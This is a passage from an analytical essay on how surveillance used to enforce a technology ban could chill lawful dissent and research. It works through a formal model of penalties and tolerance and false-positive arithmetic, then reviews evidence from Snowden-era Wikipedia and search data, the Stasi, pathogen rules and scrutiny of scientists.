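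Suppose first that the punishment is uniform, so that every act above τ carries the same penalty ψ. If her desired dissent δ is no higher than τ, she expresses all of it. If it is higher, she either retreats to τ or still expresses all of it. Her expected payoff above τ changes linearly with how much she expresses, so a compromise between τ and δ is never better than both.

If she retreats to τ, nobody punishes her and her payoff is β(1 − δ + τ). If she expresses δ, she gets the full β but expects to lose ψ(ν + (1 − ν)δ). Speaking out is better when

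β − ψν − ψ(1 − ν)δ > β − βδ + βτ.

Cancelling β and moving the terms with δ to one side gives δ(β − (1 − ν)ψ) > βτ + νψ. As long as β is greater than (1 − ν)ψ, she can divide by the bracket, and she speaks out if

δ > (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ).

If β is smaller than that, she always retreats to τ.

Suppose β = 2, τ = 0.1 and ψ = 1. With light surveillance of ν = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33. With heavy surveillance of ν = 0.8, it is 1.0 / 1.8, or about 0.56. People whose desired dissent lies between 0.33 and 0.56 would speak freely under light surveillance, but under heavy surveillance they would fall back to 0.1, which is close to silence. For someone at 0.5, for example, the expected payoff from holding back is 1.2 in both cases, while the expected payoff from speaking drops from 1.4 under light surveillance to 1.1 under heavy surveillance.

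The mildest critics keep speaking freely because the authority tolerates them, and the most determined do so because they find silence worse than punishment, but those in between go quiet. An official who heard only the remaining critics of a technology ban might conclude that opposition to it was either trivial or fanatical.

Some people would never exceed the tolerated level, however weak the surveillance. Daymude and colleagues show that defiance requires β to exceed ψ / (1 − τ), which is about 1.11 in this example. Surveillance does not appear in that condition because, in the model, the authority always notices dissent at the maximum level.

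### Penalties that grow with the offence

The pattern changes if the penalty is proportional to how far an act exceeds the authority's tolerance. Daymude and colleagues compare this to a speeding fine, whereas a government that bars every reporter it considers hostile is punishing uniformly. The penalty is now ψ(a − τ). Someone who says a little more than the authority tolerates is unlikely to be noticed and would pay little if she were. As she says more, both the risk and the penalty rise, so her expected loss grows faster and faster. If surveillance is imperfect, her payoff is highest at

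½ × (τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ)).

People whose desired dissent is below this level say everything they want to. Those above it reduce their dissent to this level or to τ, whichever is higher.

With the earlier values of β = 2, τ = 0.1 and ψ = 1, nobody would hold back. If ψ rises to 3, the formula gives about 0.34 when ν is 0.2 and about 0.22 when ν is 0.5. When ν is 0.2, a person at 0.3 would speak freely, while a person at 0.9 would say only about a third of what she wanted to. Once ν passes roughly 0.63, everyone who wants to exceed the tolerated level cuts back to 0.1.

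Proportional penalties leave moderate critics defiant and make the strongest ones tone down what they say, which is almost the reverse of what happens under uniform punishment. If surveillance is perfect, people whose boldness (β) is at least ψ say whatever they want, and everyone else retreats to the tolerated level, however strongly they feel.

A government that treated every suspected breach of its ban as attempted mass murder would be imposing something close to uniform punishment. It could keep more moderate critics in the debate by setting small penalties for small breaches, such as a late report or a mislabelled sample. This would do little to weaken its protection against the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", whom no penalty deters.

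### What happens if the government tolerates all lawful dissent

A government can ban dangerous viruses without punishing dissent. In the model, a government that permits all lawful dissent has a tolerance of 1. Nobody's desired dissent can exceed that, so everyone says what they want to. This holds even when ν is also 1, meaning the authority sees everything, so a government could in principle make everyone wear a freedom tag without deterring any lawful criticism.

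That result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that people believe the government. Daymude and colleagues show that their formulas also hold when people act on their own estimates of τ, ψ and ν, which may be wrong. Suppose the government tolerates all lawful dissent, but the student believes it tolerates only 0.1. She will behave as she would if she were right, and with the values used above, heavier surveillance will silence her if her desired dissent lies between 0.33 and 0.56. The authority in the model can also revise its policy between rounds, so someone who trusts the present government may still doubt the next one.

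The other assumption is that the authority never punishes an act within its tolerance. Schauer's explanation begins with this kind of mistaken punishment. If a lawful act is worth B to the student, and there is a probability p that she will wrongly lose L because of it, she does better to give it up whenever pL is greater than B. If p is one in a thousand, L has to be more than 1,000 times B. Her career might well be worth 1,000 times as much to her as an evening's idle reading, but perhaps not 1,000 times as much as a book she has spent years writing. Small risks of error would therefore discourage casual exploration before they discouraged committed work, and casual exploration is often how people find out what they want to work on.

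The model also leaves out Solove's and Penney's concerns. People in it mind being observed only if punishment may follow, and they do not influence one another, though Daymude and colleagues suggest adding such influence in future work. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows*, the researchers also have no data to test the model, because nobody can predict what people would have done without the authority. The thresholds are illustrations, not estimates for any real country. The model is still useful for showing that, where people fear only punishment, a government that tolerates lawful dissent can cause a chilling effect only through error or distrust.

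### How many innocent people the software would flag

If software screened the whole population, most of the people it flagged would be innocent, because real plotters are so rare. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual of one person in a million would mean 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people. If the software caught all of them but also flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter.

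The software's false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01 percent for it to flag only 100 innocent people for each plotter it caught, the ratio Bostrom thinks frightened voters might accept. It would still flag 800,000 innocent people. If it caught only half the plotters, the rate would have to be half that, or 0.005 percent.

The numbers are far smaller if inspectors monitor only specialists. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers with the skills to build advanced AI in the tens of thousands, so a group of 30,000 would be consistent with their estimate.

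| People screened once | False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Expected plotters | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.1% | 8 million | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 0.01% | 800,000 | 8,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 specialists | 0.1% | 30 | 0.03 | 1,000 |

A careful agency could investigate 30 false alarms one by one. But the ratio in the last column does not improve when the group shrinks, unless plotters are more common inside the group than outside it. If one specialist in a million is a plotter, there is about a 3 percent chance that the 30,000 specialists include one, and the agency would most likely investigate 30 innocent people and find no plotter. If one specialist in a thousand were breaking the ban, the group would contain 30 violators, and about half the people flagged would be guilty. That rate may be more realistic for a ban on AI research,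 which someone might break out of ambition or scientific curiosity without wanting to harm anyone.

The false positive rate might also be higher among specialists, since their lawful work looks more like the forbidden kind. If the software wrongly flagged 2 percent of them, that would be 600 people instead of 30.

An officer in Bostrom's Panopticon would look into a flag before it led to any punishment. If officers cleared 99 percent of the 8 million innocent people whom the software flagged, 80,000 would remain, or ten for every plotter. This would greatly reduce the harm that Schauer had in mind, but it would not remove Kagan's fear of the costs of defending oneself, or help someone who objected to an officer watching the recording at all.

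The agency could also set the software to require stronger evidence before flagging someone. It would then flag fewer innocent people but would normally miss more plotters. Officials who had to prevent every violation would have a strong reason not to make this change, because the public will remember one missed attack longer than the needless questioning of thousands of people.

### Why daily screening multiplies the errors

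All these figures are based on screening each person once, but a freedom tag would screen people continuously. If it screened everyone once a day with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would produce about 8 million false alarms every day. The 30,000 specialists would account for 30 of these a day, or nearly 11,000 a year.

If errors on different days were independent, an innocent person's chance of avoiding a false alarm for a year would be 0.999 to the power of 365, or about 69 percent. The software would wrongly flag the other 31 percent, about 9,200 specialists, at least once. To keep the yearly share at 0.1 percent, the daily false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 365,000.

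Real errors would probably not be independent, because software that misreads someone's work one day is likely to misread it the next. In the extreme case, it would flag the same 30 specialists every day and never flag the other 29,970. Fewer people would then face false alarms, but they would be the ones whose lawful research most resembled the forbidden kind. Their colleagues would soon notice which subjects drew inspections, and the biology student could choose a virus less likely to draw one before she had ever been flagged.

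## Evidence on reading, speech and political protest

No government has enforced a technology ban by monitoring its whole population, so evidence about the chilling effect has to come from surveillance done for other purposes. Much of it concerns June 2013, when newspapers began publishing secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from nine technology companies.

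PRISM was already several years old when it became widely known in June 2013. Microsoft had taken part since September 2007 and Google since January 2009, according to NSA slides cited in Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015). Researchers could compare behaviour before and after the news, but this only shows how people react to learning about surveillance. Anyone who had suspected it for years might already have changed their habits.

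### Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia

Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia is the best-known of these comparisons. He took the terrorism terms from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and found 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched them, such as "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". The articles were all legal to read, and their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 added up to 81 million.

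To check that the subjects were sensitive, Penney had 415 internet users rate them. One question asked how likely they would be to avoid a subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 2.62, slightly on the unlikely side of the midpoint of 3, although Penney takes it as a sign that people would avoid the subjects.

News reports and later papers quote drops of both about 20 percent and nearly 30 percent because Penney measured the change in two ways. The simpler way compares the articles' average monthly views, which fell from 2,775,709 before June 2013 to 2,249,095 afterwards. Penney calls this a drop of about 19.5 percent, although his figures work out to 19.0 percent.

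The other way is to fit one straight line to the months before June and another to the months after, and measure the gap where they meet. This is an interrupted time series analysis. The expected number of views in month t is

a + b·t + c·D + d·s,

where D is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards, and s is the number of months since. The monthly growth before June is b, the sudden change is c, and d is the change in monthly growth. This method gives a larger drop because views had been rising. By May 2013 they stood at 2,960,778, well above the earlier average, and the model measures the fall from there.

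The draft that Penney posted in April 2016 reported a sudden loss of 853,586 views, or 29 percent of the May figure. The press probably got its number from this draft. Menn (2016), in *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations*, reported "nearly 30 percent" for Reuters the next day. Penney's published article puts the loss at 995,085 views, or 34 percent.

The article on Hamas had a large influence on that result. It had 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war in Gaza, but averaged about 72,000 in the other months. Without this article, the sudden drop shrinks to 24 percent, but the trend changes from growth of 41,421 views a month to a decline of 26,092 a month after June 2013. With the article included, the trend did not change significantly, so Penney's suggestion of a long-term chilling effect depends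 on leaving it out.

| What Penney measured | Drop around June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 48 terrorism articles, average month before and after | 19% |
| 48 terrorism articles, sudden change (April 2016 draft) | 29% |
| 48 terrorism articles, sudden change (published) | 34% |
| 47 terrorism articles, without Hamas | 24% |
| 30 of the most privacy-sensitive terrorism articles | 26% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |
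| Articles on domestic security, two outliers removed | 19% (not significant) |
| Articles on infrastructure | 2% (not significant) |

Traffic to Wikipedia as a whole fell 15 percent that month. Few people would have stopped reading about football or television because of the NSA, so something else must have reduced traffic. Penney subtracts this overall fall from the fall for the terrorism articles, which leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points.

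### Whether readers had simply lost interest

Terrorism in the news may also have drawn readers to these articles temporarily. Two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, killing three people, and many readers would have looked up terrorism in the following weeks and lost interest by summer even if Snowden had leaked nothing. A temporary peak just before June would also raise the first of Penney's two lines and exaggerate the gap between them.

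The monthly figures partly fit this explanation. Views rose from a low of about 2.2 million to 3.0 million just before the revelations, and within two months they were back at 2.2 million, as Menn describes. So the initial fall took them to the bottom of their earlier range, as one would expect if a burst of interest had ended. But they later dipped below 2.0 million, lower than in any of the 16 months before June, which a fading burst of interest can't explain.

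The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praises Penney's care but points out that he counted only desktop views while readers were gradually moving to phones, which might explain the drop he found. His figures for the whole of Wikipedia included phones, so their continued growth is not a fair comparison. However, a gradual move to phones can hardly account for a sudden drop in one month.

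In Penney's comparison groups, traffic to articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" and "Port authority", fell by only 2 percent, and traffic to articles on domestic security agencies fell by 7 percent once he had corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. With the same correction, traffic to the sensitive terrorism articles fell by about 25 percent. A general fall in traffic is therefore unlikely to explain the whole of that drop. The comparison is weaker evidence against the news explanation, because a bombing sends far fewer readers to an article about bridges than to one about suicide attacks.

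A better test is whether the most sensitive terrorism articles lost the most readers, since the same news would affect traffic to all of them. The 30 sensitive articles lost about 226,000 views, or 26 percent. The 47 articles left after excluding the one on Hamas lost about 694,000, so the other 17, nearly all of them less sensitive, must have lost about 468,000, or roughly 23 percent. If fear of the NSA had caused most of the drop, the gap would probably be wider, although the ratings may not have separated the two groups well.

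The study is therefore consistent with a chilling effect but doesn't isolate one, because fear and fading interest may each explain some of the remaining 10 points. Penney also acknowledges that people could have read the same material elsewhere and that he didn't know which countries the readers were in.

### Google searches

Marthews and Tucker dealt with the news problem more directly. They collected weekly data for 2013 on 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. The terms came from Google's 50 most popular searches of the year, the same Homeland Security list, and a list of embarrassing subjects that a group of young professionals drew up. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend. The ratings were necessary because the Homeland Security list included harmless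 words such as "agriculture".

Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 percent after the Snowden revelations, according to the 2015 version of *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. The result held when Marthews and Tucker controlled for the number of news stories, and they tested other dates to see whether the same pattern would appear by chance. In the United States, the drop was mainly in these terms, but people in the other countries also searched less for personally embarrassing subjects, which suggests that their trust in American companies had fallen more generally.

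Estimates of the size of the fall in searches have varied. Penney and Menn both cite a figure of 5 percent from the earlier research, which Marthews and Tucker (2014) first posted under the same title as the 2015 version. Two tweets linking to a report on the 2014 version said Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. StatsChat also described the change as limited to the United States, whereas the 2015 version reports it across countries.

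Google's data make the size of the chilling effect hard to judge. The company publishes each term's share of all searches, scaled from 0 to 100, rather than the number of searches. If total searches rose by 10 percent and searches for "dirty bomb" stayed the same, the term's share would fall by 9 percent even though nobody had avoided it. Some people may also have changed search engines. DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, gained many users after June 2013 but had only 0.4 percent of Google's traffic at the end of the year. Switching to DuckDuckGo could explain even a 5 percent fall only if people had moved their sensitive searches there at more than ten times the rate of their other searches.

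It is also uncertain how long the change lasted. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, between May 2013 and January 2014. Penney reports that Preibusch found immediate changes in behaviour that "faded quickly". Penney's data run seven months longer and show no such recovery once the Hamas article is removed, but the move to phones would produce the same pattern. Neither study can show what would happen after ten years.

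### What people say they would do

Researchers can use surveys to ask people why they changed their behaviour, which page views don't show. Strategic Study India (2016) reports a survey in which 87 percent of American adults had heard of the Snowden stories, and about a third of those said they had changed their internet or phone habits as a result. Thirteen percent avoided certain terms online, and 14 percent were talking more in person instead of by phone. These shares are modest, and people who feel strongly about privacy may remember or report more change than they made.

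PEN America, an organization that defends free expression, surveyed just over 500 American writers in autumn 2013. Twenty-eight percent said they had curtailed or avoided social media, and 16 percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic. Marthews and Tucker quote the 28 percent as the share who had censored themselves, but it covers only social media use. The 16 percent figure is more relevant to dissent, because a writer can leave social media and still express an opinion elsewhere. Both figures come from members who chose to answer a survey about surveillance, and PEN had no earlier survey to compare them with.

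For a 2017 article, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to a law against online bullying, monitoring by the government, monitoring by companies, and a legal notice accusing them personally of breaking a rule. Sixty-two percent said that government monitoring would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics. Government monitoring and the personal notice had the strongest effects overall. Women and younger people were more likely to say they would hold back. Some respondents said they would hold back even if the notice went to a friend.

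This supports his prediction that personal threats deter people more than general ones, but the situations were hypothetical. People often say they care about privacy and then share personal information online anyway, which researchers call the privacy paradox, so the 62 percent figure is a better measure of people's unease than of what they would do.

### An experiment on unpopular opinions

The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether a reminder of surveillance would make people keep unpopular opinions to themselves. In January 2015, 255 American adults took an online survey in which 121 of them, chosen at random, read three times that the NSA monitors the online activities of individual citizens. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq, and said how likely they would be to comment on it, share it, like it or write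 a post of their own. They also gave their view of the airstrikes and guessed what most Americans thought.

The reminder had no detectable effect overall or on people who believed they were in the minority. A difference appeared only when Stoycheff also considered how justified people thought the surveillance was. Most participants supported or tolerated it. Among them, the reminder made people speak up more if they agreed with the majority and less if they did not, as Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* explains. People who objected to the surveillance did not follow this pattern.

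If the result is right, the people most likely to stay silent under a technology ban would be those who accept the monitoring but disagree with the majority about something else. The biology student could easily think it reasonable for the government to look for people making dangerous viruses and still believe that the list of banned viruses is too long. Public support for monitoring would then be poor evidence that it does not harm debate.

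But 255 people is a small sample for an effect that depends on the reminder, the person's position and her view of surveillance. Stoycheff assigned the reminder at random but couldn't assign people's attitudes, which may go along with other traits, such as deference to authority. The participants also said only what they would do about one invented post. The effect appeared in subgroups after the simpler tests had failed, so confirming it would take a larger study.

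Other evidence suggests that people keep quiet because of their audience as much as the government. The Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* found that people who thought their online friends disagreed with them about the Snowden story were less likely to discuss it, in person as well as online. According to figures quoted in The Week's *Poll*, 86 percent of Americans were willing to talk about the NSA's programme in person, but only 42 percent of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it there. Many of those unwilling to post may have been more worried about arguments with people they knew than about the NSA.

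A 2013 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform. Penney notes that participants had partly chosen their own exposure, so those who accepted it may have been the people who minded it least or already behaved as others expected.

### Informers in East Germany

East Germans lived under more intense surveillance than any of these Americans. By the late 1980s the Stasi, the secret police, had roughly one unofficial informer for every hundred inhabitants. These informers reported on colleagues, neighbours, friends and sometimes relatives. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch asked whether the places with the most informers still differed from the rest after German reunification in 1990.

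The Stasi's district offices had some freedom in how they worked, and some recruited informers more heavily than others. The economists therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which were similar in other ways but had answered to different offices. Simply comparing counties with many and few informers could have misled them, because the Stasi may have recruited more where it expected opposition. Differences between districts are less likely to reflect how rebellious a particular county was.

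People in the more heavily watched counties trusted other people and institutions less, long after the Stasi was gone. These counties also had lower incomes, more unemployment and fewer self-employed people. A 2015 version of the research, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance*, also reported fewer patents per person, the closest of these measures to lawful research.

The patent result is suggestive but hard to interpret. The same version reports that the heavily watched counties lost more of their population in the 1990s and 2000s. If engineers were among those who left, the counties would have had fewer patents even if those who stayed were as inventive as before. Patents also measure commercial inventions, and an engineer who is afraid of surveillance can still patent something like an improved pump.

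The loss of trust could also have two causes. Being watched may have taught people to be careful with each other, or they may have lost trust afterwards, when the government opened the Stasi's files in 1992 and many East Germans found out which friend had informed on them. The second cause would matter less under surveillance by cameras and software than by human informers, but it would still matter for an AI treaty that relies on interviews and whistleblowers.

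Comparing counties probably misses much of the Stasi's effect. People in every county knew that informers might be listening, and any fear that was the same everywhere would not show up as a difference between counties. The results show only how much more harm heavier spying did than lighter spying.

### Digital surveillance and protest

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while spending on public goods fell. Xu argues that a dictator who doesn't know who his opponents are has to keep everyone content. Once surveillance identifies them, he can arrest those few and spend less on everybody else.

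*AI-tocracy*, by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), combines Chinese local governments' purchasing records with data on protests and other unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and places that had bought more of it had less unrest later.

Neither result isolates the chilling effect. Protest can decline because people are afraid to join, because the police arrest the organizers, or because officers arrive before a crowd has formed. Only the first is self-censorship, though the outcome may be much the same for a movement trying to gather its first supporters. The Chinese government also used these systems against protest deliberately, so the results are evidence of what such equipment can do when officials turn it on dissent, but only weak evidence of its effect when they do not.

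Interviews help explain how fear spreads between people. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2024), by Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues, draws on interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe with people who censored what they said and became wary of those they dealt with, which made it harder to work together politically. This is hard to see in page views, because someone who reads as much as before may still have stopped calling her friends. But interviews cannot show how common the reaction is, and people in both countries had reason to fear violence as well as surveillance.

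### What carries over to a technology ban

Marthews and Tucker later wrote that it was "now well established empirically" that government surveillance has chilling effects. Search data, surveys and the Stasi study all support that claim, but the size of the effects is much less certain. Studies of actual behaviour found falls of around 5 to 10 percent in sensitive Google searches and perhaps 10 percentage points in views of the terrorism articles on Wikipedia, though the news may have caused some of that.

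A narrow system may have a smaller effect than these numbers suggest. The NSA's surveillance was secret, and even after June 2013 readers could not know which searches would attract attention or what would happen if they did. A government that published a list of twelve banned viruses and checked only DNA orders would remove most of that uncertainty. Traffic to Penney's infrastructure articles also stayed steady, which suggests that whatever happened in 2013 did not affect every subject connected with security.

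The chilling effect, if there was one, extended beyond instructions for making weapons. The Wikipedia articles Penney studied covered political subjects such as eco-terrorism and jihad, which voters need to read about to judge a government's policy. Under the virus ban, the equivalent would be people avoiding reading about the history of epidemics or the arguments against the list, as well as laboratory methods.

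These numbers are probably too low for a total surveillance system. Americans who worried about the NSA could change search engines, borrow a book or talk face to face, and 14 percent of those who had heard the Snowden news did talk face to face more. Bostrom's freedom tag would record both the book and the conversation. It would also remind people of the surveillance every time they put it on, whereas the Snowden story eventually stopped being front-page news. The Stasi study is closer to this situation, but the informers it covers served a dictatorship that punished dissent, which a democracy enforcing a ban might not do.

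Even an accurate average would not show how the decline was spread among readers, because Wikipedia counts views rather than visitors. A drop of 10 percent could mean that every reader looked at slightly fewer articles, which would be a minor loss, or that one reader in ten stopped altogether. The latter could remove a tenth of the people who might have gone on to study the subject or question the policy. The loss to dissent would be even larger if the most cautious readers also held the most unpopular opinions.

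## Evidence on scientists who work under monitoring

Governments already vet, inspect and investigate some scientists, who are much more like the people a technology ban would affect than Wikipedia's readers are. Scientists also leave better records, such as papers, co-authors and grants, which researchers can use to check whether scientists under monitoring gave up only restricted work or related lawful work as well.

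### Laboratories that handle listed pathogens

The imagined ban on twelve viruses resembles the American rules on "select agents", a government list of dangerous microbes and toxins. The rules go back to 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security* that no law prevented anyone from acquiring plague. Harris eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud for faxing false information to the supplier.

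Congress then ordered a list of dangerous biological agents, and from 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving any of them. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, two new laws extended the rules to anyone who possessed a listed agent. Laboratories had to register, admit inspectors and submit their staff's fingerprints for a security check. By the end of 2012 the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities to work with the agents.

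Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which is not on the US select agent list, as a control. They also separated papers that required live, virulent microbes from those that did not.

Scientists published more papers a year on both pathogens, and more institutions took part in the research. But funding rose faster than the number of papers, so scientists published fewer papers per million dollars.

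| Organism | Papers per US$1 million before 2002 | Papers per US$1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

After 2002, the cost per paper rose by a factor of 5.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for an unlisted bacterium used as a control. Dividing by the control's increase gives a rise by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

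Morse doubts that the rules explain all of this. He works for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps enforce them, but his objections are reasonable. Universities were moving more of their scientists' salaries onto grants, laboratory animals were becoming more expensive, and the kind of research may have changed. The comparison with *Klebsiella* should account for the change in salaries. It can't rule out a shift towards testing vaccines on primates in high-security laboratories, which would have raised costs mainly for anthrax and Ebola research. Germany would be a useful further comparison because it did not pass new biosecurity laws after 2001.

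Some of the extra cost clearly came from the rules. Elizabeth Casman, one of Dias's co-authors, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that laboratories were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls. Scientists had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample from one container to another. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said that in 1998 she got clearance for the most secure type of laboratory in about a month. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a less secure one for training, though the army adds its own rules.

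These costs are not a chilling effect in the strict sense, because a laboratory can be unable to afford guards without being afraid. To study fear, Sutton (2009) wrote to 509 leaders of biodefence projects and received 198 replies, which she reported in *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety*. She asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, their concern about accidentally breaking the rules and damaging their careers, and 64 percent chose 3, 4 or 5. When she asked about injury or death at work, 84 percent chose 1, 2 or 3. Sutton treats these results as near opposites, but both figures include everyone who chose 3, so the contrast is weaker than it looks.

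Ninety-three percent of the same researchers said that the government should regulate select agents. Many wanted more specific rules, with 88 percent wanting them for biosafety training and 76 percent for training in how to comply. They feared that they might misjudge what the rules allowed, which is the first fear on Justice Kagan's list.

### Work that the pathogen rules reached by accident

A few scientists destroyed their microbial collections in response to the government's Select Agent and Toxin List. Casadevall and Imperiale (2010), in *Destruction of Microbial Collections in Response to Select Agent and Toxin List*, used a questionnaire to confirm at least 13 cases. Anne Vidaver, a plant pathologist interviewed for KUNC's *Curbs on pathogens pose dilemma for scientists* (2011), had spent a few years studying a bacterium that makes grass poisonous to sheep when the government added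 it to the list. She couldn't raise the money for the new security measures, so she destroyed her cultures. A government laboratory kept duplicates, but she knew of colleagues who had destroyed unique samples.

Nobody knows how common this was. Imperiale said the survey could not show what share of strains was lost, and Morse added that some collections may have disappeared earlier for lack of money. The CDC said it helps scientists move unwanted microbes to approved laboratories and has often paid for shipping. Casadevall replied that arranging a transfer takes more time than most doctors and researchers have. A hospital that finds a listed microbe in a patient has only a few days to transfer or destroy it, and destroying it is easier.

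The best evidence of spillover in this field comes from international collaboration. Dias and colleagues found that American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues after 2002. But collaboration on anthrax shrank in papers that did not require live, virulent bacteria, the work that the rules on possession should have affected least. Scientists may have avoided anything with "anthrax" in the title, or foreign partners may have found Americans too slow to work with. The decline could also be due to chance, since the team compared many measures and found growth in most of them.

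The team also found that many new scientists entered the field and then left, which did not happen with the control organism. Some may have been students who changed subject after finishing their degrees. If the newcomers left because of the rules, counts of papers would understate the loss, because new arrivals would keep replacing people who had only begun to learn the subject.

### Investigations of scientists with Chinese collaborators

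The pathogen rules apply to laboratories because of the materials they hold, but two programmes that the US government began in 2018 focused on scientists' links with another country. The Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to counter the theft of technology. The initiative charged about two dozen academic scientists before it formally ended in February 2022, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the NIH's known cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90 percent of the cases concerned China.

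Writing papers with Chinese colleagues remained legal. The NIH mostly objected when scientists failed to report foreign support. If scientists had responded only to the reporting rule, they would have reported that support more carefully and kept writing those papers.

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. Their control group was 78,086 scientists who had foreign co-authors but none in China. They compared how each group's output changed from 2015–2018 to 2019–2021, allowing for differences in ethnicity and earlier productivity.

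Scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected from the control group's trend, and their papers attracted 10.1 percent fewer citations. The two groups' trends had been parallel before 2019. The declines were larger for scientists of Asian heritage than for others with Chinese ties.

Most of the fall in papers and citations probably came from scientists whom nobody had investigated. The 214 scientists known to have been investigated equal only 0.6 percent of the group of 35,140. Even if all 214 had belonged to that group, had been typical of it, and had stopped publishing altogether, they would explain less than half of the fall in papers and about a quarter of the fall in citations on the logarithmic scale that Jia and colleagues use.

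Fear is only one possible reason for the decline. The team interviewed 12 scientists, who described losing NIH money, having fewer students and collaborators from China, and being reluctant to start new projects with Chinese institutions. Only the reluctance is a chilling effect. Several said they had moved to other topics as a result, which made them somewhat less productive. The pandemic also disrupted work with China from 2020, but the decline began in 2019 and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on Chinese collaboration.

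The fall in citations may also exaggerate the damage. A paper with a Chinese co-author probably gets some of its citations from the co-author's colleagues in China. If the American scientist publishes equally good work without the co-author, those citations disappear. The 2.1 percent fall in papers does not have this problem, but it covers only three years, and a project that a scientist decided against in 2019 might not have produced a paper until 2022.

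*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin who held tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. They found widespread fear and anxiety, which led people to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. They also found, from affiliations on 2.3 million papers, a steady increase in scientists of Chinese origin moving back to China. Better jobs in China could have drawn some of them, so this trend is weaker evidence than the comparison by Jia and colleagues. The avoided grants are a clearer sign of spillover, because a scientist who gives up federal money to escape scrutiny may give up research that has nothing to do with China.

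### Scientists whose names appeared on a list

The scientists in the studies described so far had something to fear from the law, but those in *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner 2008) had broken no rule and lost no money. In July 2003 a congressman, Patrick Toomey, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. That October a committee employee accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. A conservative lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and cancelled none.

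Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists two to three years later and then surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied. Fifty-one percent said they now kept "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" out of the titles and summaries of their grant applications. One wrote that they now studied "women at risk" instead of sex workers. Another 7 percent had made their studies less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities. Seventeen percent, about 14 people, had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four had changed careers or jobs, including one who left the country and one who left academic research.

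Ten percent instead felt proud to be on the list, and several called it a badge of honour. But even they censored themselves when they applied for grants.

Kempner had no comparison group and relied on people's memories, so she does not claim to have shown that the controversy caused these changes. Scientists adjust their proposals to what funders want even without a controversy. People with strong feelings may also have been more likely to take part, which could bias the result in either direction. Eight people were eager to talk, while three refused because they feared someone might subpoena their answers.

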